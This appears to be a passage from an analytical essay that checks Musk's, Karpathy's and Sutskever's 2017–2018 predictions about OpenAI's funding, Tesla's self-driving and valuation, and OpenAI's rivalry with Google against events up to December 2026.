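Karpathy's idea that compute might be sufficient looks weaker, because he based it partly on the claim that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. OpenAI's language models, which earn most of its revenue, use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, so OpenAI needed a new design as well as chips. Karpathy had worried that Google would copy OpenAI's research, but in this case the copying was done by OpenAI.

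Sutskever's July 2017 forecasts were too optimistic about time and cost. He expected that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing open theorem, consistently win programming competitions and produce convincing chatbots. The last three happened, but two to six years late. Robotics is still unsolved, and Musk told Tesla's shareholders in December 2026 that he did not expect a useful robot to be made at scale until around the end of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

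Sutskever also thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI and its partners have spent far more than that. People still disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI, but his figure was too low either way.

### Did OpenAI need billions a year?

In December 2018 Musk demanded "billions per year immediately". OpenAI did come to need billions, but not immediately. From 2019 to 2022 Microsoft invested about $3 billion, or roughly $750 million a year, and other investors added smaller sums. In those four years OpenAI built GPT-3, the language model that made the company's name among researchers, and launched ChatGPT. Almost all of the money in the table arrived after that.

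By October 2020 Altman agreed with Musk about the longer term. Using Musk's phrase from February 2018, he texted that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars".

Musk was probably right that OpenAI could not raise $10 billion from donors, since nobody appears to have offered the nonprofit a gift close to that size. A little over five years after he said so, Microsoft alone promised about that much as an investment.

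### Did full self-driving arrive in two to three years?

For Karpathy's forecast to hold, Tesla needed a working system by early 2021 at the latest, and it missed that deadline by years. Tesla began public robotaxi rides on 22 June 2025, in an area of about 20 square miles in Austin, Texas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that the service started with 10 to 12 cars and human supervision.

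The robotaxi service has grown quickly since then. In July 2026 Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted that Tesla had not explained whether this total included supervised driving. Unsupervised driving alone could account for the increase, because a fleet of 1,300 vehicles, the latest outside estimate, would have needed to average only about 55 miles per vehicle per day. Waymo, Google's sister company, had passed 200 million miles by August.

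Cars that customers own still need an attentive driver. About 1.7 million customers pay for the software, but the Dutch regulator that approved it in April 2026 classes it as driver assistance, and in China drivers must keep both hands on the wheel. In April 2026 Musk told investors that customers would "probably" get driving without supervision by the end of the year. In October Tesla's head of AI software pushed that date back to around the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that even then it would work only where the robotaxis already operate. On 3 December Musk was "99% confident" that it would work everywhere on Earth in 2027, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026).

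Karpathy's forecast was more than four years too early for a small taxi service and at least six years too early for the cars he expected Tesla to sell. In his defense, he had counted on OpenAI's help, which Tesla did not get after 2017. A few dozen researchers seem unlikely to have saved six years, but nobody can test this.

Waymo's experience makes the self-driving forecast look less unrealistic, but it also makes the business plan look worse. In October 2020, within the period Karpathy had forecast, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The service used more expensive sensors than Tesla's cars, covered a small area, and brought in far less money than a leading AI laboratory needs. Even if Tesla had achieved self-driving on time, it might have waited years for the profits.

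### Did Tesla become worth hundreds of billions?

Karpathy's forecast for Tesla's market capitalisation came true quickly. Assuming he meant several hundred billion dollars, Tesla reached that in 2020 and ended the year worth more than $600 billion. It was worth $1.62 trillion on 4 December 2026, according to *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung*.

Tesla did not have a working full self-driving system in 2020, so such a system cannot have caused the rise in its share price. Tesla had begun to make steady profits from cars, it joined the S&P 500 share index that December, and low interest rates were pushing up the share prices of most fast-growing companies. Hopes for self-driving probably helped too, though no one can say how much. Investors still value Tesla mainly on its prospects. In December 2026 its shares cost 193 times its expected annual profit, a price that depends on robotaxis,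 robots and a possible merger with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

That ratio implies an expected profit of about $8.4 billion a year, less than OpenAI's adjusted loss in a single quarter. If all 1.74 million subscribers to Tesla's self-driving software paid $100 a month, a round figure chosen for illustration, Tesla would receive about $2.1 billion a year, enough to cover OpenAI's spending for nine days. Tesla does not generate as much cash as Karpathy's plan would have needed by 2026.

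Tesla did become very good at raising money. In 2020 it sold about $12 billion of new shares, twelve times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by then. Tesla could cover losses at OpenAI's current rate, about $44 billion a year, by selling new shares worth less than 3 per cent of its value each year. So Karpathy was close to right about how much money Tesla could provide, though wrong about where it would come from. An AI laboratory inside Tesla would have had a difficult 2018 and 2019, and then access to more capital than OpenAI had until 2023.

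### Was Tesla the only source?

Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon have each committed more than $10 billion to OpenAI, so Musk was wrong to claim on 1 February 2018 that Tesla was the only source of funding. Karpathy had dismissed Amazon because of its "incompatible company DNA", yet Amazon made the largest commitment in the 2026 round. By then, eight years after his email, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so the commitment is weak evidence of whether Amazon would have rescued a small laboratory in 2018.

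In January 2018, Karpathy could not see anything other than Tesla giving OpenAI "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade", that is, by January 2028. OpenAI now has the capital, but it is doubtful that this funding is sustainable, since OpenAI depends on new investors and recently had to settle for half of what it wanted.

Karpathy's objections to a for-profit OpenAI, that a product would be slow to build and would distract the researchers, were partly right. ChatGPT took almost five years, but it grew out of the research, and Altman had already told Musk in December 2018 that he hoped for "a good dialogue bot" the following year. OpenAI's revenue reached $1 billion within a year of ChatGPT's launch and $13.1 billion in 2025. The worry about distraction was more justified. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that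 safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Could OpenAI rival Google?

By 2026 OpenAI was clearly a rival to Google. About 100 million people paid for ChatGPT in the autumn. They were 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which puts the total at nearly 1.2 billion. In March OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT received six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next AI application. She had an incentive to impress investors, but the lead would be large even if she exaggerated.

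Musk had also predicted that "everyone except for Google" would become irrelevant. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is another counterexample. It reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI did, although the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

One part of Karpathy's argument has held up well. Google can still easily pay for AI research out of its profits, while OpenAI cannot. OpenAI also rents computing from Google again, after planning in 2018 to move its computing to Microsoft. By 2026 Google was one of OpenAI's five cloud suppliers, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*.

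### Did OpenAI swap Tesla for Microsoft?

In September 2020, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote on social media that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman replied the next month, in texts published by The Verge, that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get many billions "with the least compromise". Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, but OpenAI could still offer the model to everyone else. Musk advised him to "at least change the name".

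On paper, OpenAI was much freer with Microsoft as an investor than it would have been inside Tesla under Musk. Microsoft had bought a share of the profits, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the company.

In practice, Microsoft had more influence than its contract gave it. Musk wrote to Altman in May 2023 that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". The best evidence for this came that November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had no vote. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, and nearly all the staff threatened to accept. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, though the board also gave way because the staff were on his side.

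The main difference is that OpenAI could later reduce its dependence on Microsoft. By 2026 it was also buying computing from Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, and chips from several companies, including Cerebras, the start-up its founders had considered buying in 2017. Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's main service for software developers, but Amazon got exclusive rights to a newer product for managing AI agents. A Tesla subsidiary could hardly have brought in Tesla's competitors as part-owners to offset its parent's influence. Altman's phrase, "the least compromise", seems about right, though the compromise was large.

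### What happened to Tesla's own plan?

Musk never launched the laboratory that Zilis had drafted an announcement for in November 2017. The plan was still active in March 2018, when she told him that Karpathy had three candidates to hire and was writing text for a possible announcement. It would present Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab", which Zilis called "tricky messaging". Tesla held its first big public event to recruit AI researchers in August 2021, and by then it wanted them to work on cars and robots. Karpathy left Tesla in 2022.

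In 2023 Musk founded xAI outside Tesla. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued he sued only once he had a competing company. Founding xAI outside Tesla also undermined his claim that only Tesla could pay for such work. xAI raised money from outside investors, including $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain as part of a $20 billion round, and then merged with SpaceX. In January 2026, eight years after Karpathy's email, Tesla agreed to put about $2 billion into the same round as a minority investor.

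Musk still expects Tesla to build AGI. In March 2026 he posted that it would be "one of the companies to make AGI" and probably the first to do so in humanoid form. That claim is much weaker than "the only path", because it leaves room for other companies. He also no longer expects car sales to provide most of the money. In December he guessed that humanoid robots would eventually bring in about 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue and the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel, about 15 per cent.

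Tesla may still end up with a large AI laboratory. Its chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were making progress on a possible combination but had not reached an agreement. Each company has set up a special committee to examine the deal, and holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to vote for it, but nobody seems to have planned similar steps for OpenAI in 2018.

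### Why success does not settle the odds

After the verdict in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that Musk had "a long history of very bad predictions" about OpenAI, CBS News reported. OpenAI's success is evidence against those predictions, but weaker evidence than it seems.

Musk's 0 per cent forecast applied only without a "dramatic change in execution and resources", and OpenAI then changed both. Nobody can know how OpenAI would have done on donations alone, and his warnings may have pushed the others at OpenAI to raise more.

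OpenAI's success doesn't prove the pessimistic forecasts wrong, because unlikely things happen. Suppose that someone in 2018 thought OpenAI's chance of success was either 2 per cent or 20 per cent, and considered the lower figure nine times as likely to be right. Success is ten times as probable if the true figure was 20 per cent. After seeing OpenAI succeed, this person should lower their confidence in the 2 per cent figure from 90 per cent to about 47 per cent, which still leaves a nearly even chance that the pessimists had the odds right and OpenAI was lucky.

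People also tend to judge the forecasts of 2018 by OpenAI, which succeeded. Element AI, a Montreal start-up, raised about $250 million to build an independent AI business and sold itself to the software company ServiceNow in 2020 for roughly that amount. If someone had told its founders, as Musk told OpenAI's, that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, that person would look wise today.

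A fairer test of Musk's forecasts is whether they fit what he knew at the time. His pessimism about a donation-funded OpenAI and his low estimate of Tesla's own chances both did. His claim that Tesla was the only path did not, because Brockman had told him about five hours earlier that investors had a "very large appetite" for OpenAI.
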